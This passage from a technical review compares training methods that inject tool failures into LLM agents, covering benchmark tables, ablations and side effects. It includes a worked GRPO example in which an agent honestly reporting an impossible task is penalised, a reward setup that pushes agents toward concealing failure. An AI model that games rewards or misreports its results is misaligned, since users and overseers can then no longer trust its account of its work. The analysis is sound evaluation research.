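| Agent | τ²-bench, clean | τ²-bench, tool noise | VitaBench, clean | VitaBench, tool noise | Overall, with noise |
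|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26.2 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| EnvScaler | 37.9 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 18.2 |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 38.4 | 17.5 | 9.4 | 29.1 |

Most of the improvement on τ²-bench comes from the agent being more capable in general, rather than especially good at handling broken tools. The untrained model kept 54% of its clean score under tool noise, and Agent-Reflex kept 62%. If Agent-Reflex had kept only 54%, it would still have scored about 33 under noise. On VitaBench the share rose more, from 29% to 54%, though from very low scores. These percentages are approximate, because the noisy score also requires that the disturbance never diverts the agent from its task.

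Dong and colleagues ran five ablations, each removing one part of the method, but none removed the injected failures. Three removed a type of fine-tuning data, one removed the use of rules in reinforcement learning, and one removed a weighting within that step. Each removal lowered the overall score by about 2 to 4 points. The rules and the data built from them clearly matter, but these ablations don't measure how much of the 17-point gain over the untrained model came from the failures.

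Dong and colleagues also varied the share of disturbed rollouts and report only minor fluctuations, but they give neither the scores nor the shares they tested. If those shares included zero, the result would suggest that failures in the reinforcement learning stage contributed little.

A more detailed analysis also suggests that the rules helped. Among the tool disturbances, Agent-Reflex clearly outperformed both other agents only on misleading and incomplete replies. The injected failures came from a log of visible error messages, so the agent had little direct practice with silent failures. Its skill at handling them more likely came from the rules about reading records back and comparing them with the request.

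#### Noisy tools and difficult users together

NoisyAgent, the method from *Learning to Act under Noise*, comes closer to isolating the effect of disturbances, because Chen and colleagues also trained a matching version without them. But they did not train a version with only faulty tools or only difficult users.

Chen and colleagues looked at 23 retail tasks that their agent completed under noise and the untrained model did not. In 78% of them, the untrained model gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. After rate-limit errors and corrupted fields, the untrained model started recommending desk lamps, while the trained agent processed both returns. Since the comparison is with an untrained model, ordinary reinforcement learning might have corrected some of this behaviour too.

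NoisyAgent's training tasks also came from τ²-bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks the noisy tests are based on, so its overall score of 25.9 in Dong and colleagues' comparison isn't a fair measure of how it would do with unfamiliar tools.

### What injected failures cost

Developers have reason to fear four side effects, but the experiments measured only some of them.

| Possible cost | Measured | Still only feared |
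|---|---|---|
| Lower clean accuracy | NoisyAgent, ToolRL-DR | PALADIN, Agent-Reflex |
| Needless retries and checks | Number of calls or steps in NoisyAgent and PALADIN | Whether the extra steps were needless |
| Learning the wording of errors | None | PALADIN, NoisyAgent and, to a lesser extent, Agent-Reflex |
| Penalties for impossible tasks | None | NoisyAgent, Agent-Reflex |

#### Lower clean accuracy

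NoisyAgent gives the clearest evidence of harm, because disturbing every rollout removed nearly all the benefit of training, even on clean tests. ToolRL-DR altered every example and detected no loss, but with a margin of error of 6.5 points, it could have missed a moderate one.

Task length may explain the difference. A ToolRL example requires only one call, and the correct call remains available after the alteration. In a long delivery task, several bad replies can leave too few successful rollouts to learn from. PALADIN avoids this problem by using supervised fine-tuning, which gives the agent a recovery to imitate.

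Vuddanti and colleagues kept 20% of their examples free of failures to protect ordinary tool use. Their task success score combines tests with and without failures, so we can't tell from it whether the precaution worked. Agent-Reflex's scores on tests without failures rose on both benchmarks, but the rules and extra practice could have offset any harm from the added failures.

Dong and colleagues got a more worrying result when they reproduced NoisyAgent. The agent scored 35.6 on BFCL, which was not used in its training, compared with 40.4 for Qwen3-8B without this training. Its score on one set of simple single-turn calls fell from 90.2 to 65.4. The noise may not have caused these declines, because an agent trained with Simia's emulated environments, which had no deliberately injected service faults, scored only 23.9 on BFCL in the same comparison. Training on a narrow set of tasks could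 explain why both agents did worse. Training a version of NoisyAgent on the same tasks without noise would help show whether noise contributed.

#### Needless retries and checks

Vuddanti and colleagues measure efficiency as one divided by the average number of steps per task. Their scores imply that PALADIN raised the average from 2.1 to 3.2 steps for Gemma and from 2.3 to 3.1 for Llama, but lowered it from 3.2 to 2.8 for Qwen. The increases may be reasonable, because recovering from a failure takes at least one more step than giving up.

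NoisyAgent made fewer tool calls than the agent trained without noise, but it wrote about twice as much text. It produced 4,248 tokens on disturbed retail tasks, compared with 2,180 for the other agent, and 3,923 compared with 1,982 on clean ones. The user therefore pays for longer answers even when every tool works. Chen and colleagues suggest that the more detailed answers may reduce the need for further calls.

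The concern with ToolRL-DR is that a more persistent agent will also repeat calls it shouldn't, such as a booking that already succeeded. The clean test can't detect this because it ends after scoring one call.

A retry can be unsafe as well as wasteful. The timeout entry in PALADIN's dictionary recommends retrying with growing delays but doesn't include checking whether the first call took effect, so an agent that followed it could book a second room. Dong and colleagues' list of errors recommends checking for a change before retrying, and their recovery rules record whether an action can be reversed or may have taken partial effect. None of the four studies reports how often an agent repeated an action that had already gone through.

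#### Learning the wording instead of the situation

ToolRL-DR can't have gained its advantage by memorising error messages, because its added training contained no runtime errors. The six error messages in AgentRobustBench were as new to it as to the agent trained on clean examples.

PALADIN is more at risk of relying on particular phrases, because its advice depends on matching a new error to a known one, and many of its test errors come from the same collection as the training errors. Recovery rates fell by 15 to 31 points without the matching. That drop measures the value of the advice, not how much the agent relies on particular phrases.

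Agent-Reflex takes its messages from real errors, and Wang and colleagues created the test disturbances separately, so Agent-Reflex's gains on visible errors are reasonable evidence that it learned more than a few phrases. NoisyAgent uses a language model to write its disturbances, which should vary the wording, but its training and test disturbances are in very similar categories.

A researcher could measure how much the trained agent's recovery depends on the wording and format of an error by giving it the same timeout in the training wording, in a paraphrase and in another service's format, then comparing the recovery rates.

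#### Penalties for tasks that an error made impossible

Injected errors can turn a solvable task into an impossible one, and the agent then loses reward however sensibly it behaves. The size of the penalty depends on how the developer groups the rollouts. Suppose that six clean rollouts of a booking task succeed. In two more rollouts the booking tool fails. One agent recovers, but in the other rollout the error never clears and the agent correctly reports that it couldn't book the room. If the score counts only completed bookings, GRPO gives these advantages:

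| Rollout | All eight in one group | Clean and disturbed rollouts in separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +0.38 | 0 |
| Recovery after an error | +0.38 | +1 |
| Honest report after a lasting error | −2.65 | −1 |

Agent-Reflex puts all eight rollouts in one group, while NoisyAgent groups the disturbed rollouts separately. In a single group, the recovery gets no more credit than an ordinary success, and the honest report is penalised heavily. With separate groups, the recovery gets more credit and the honest report a smaller penalty. If the task had been impossible in both disturbed rollouts, each would have had an advantage of zero with separate groups and about −1.7 with a single group.

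Dong and colleagues reduce this risk in their fine-tuning data by keeping a disturbed task only if a program can verify a recovery. They take their reinforcement learning tasks from another collection and don't describe the same check for those tasks. Chen and colleagues keep the task solvable when they alter the user's behaviour, but don't describe a similar check for misleading tool replies.

PALADIN avoids the penalty because it uses supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. In its dictionary, the recommended response to a permission denial is to stop and report the problem, and its examples include attempts that end this way.
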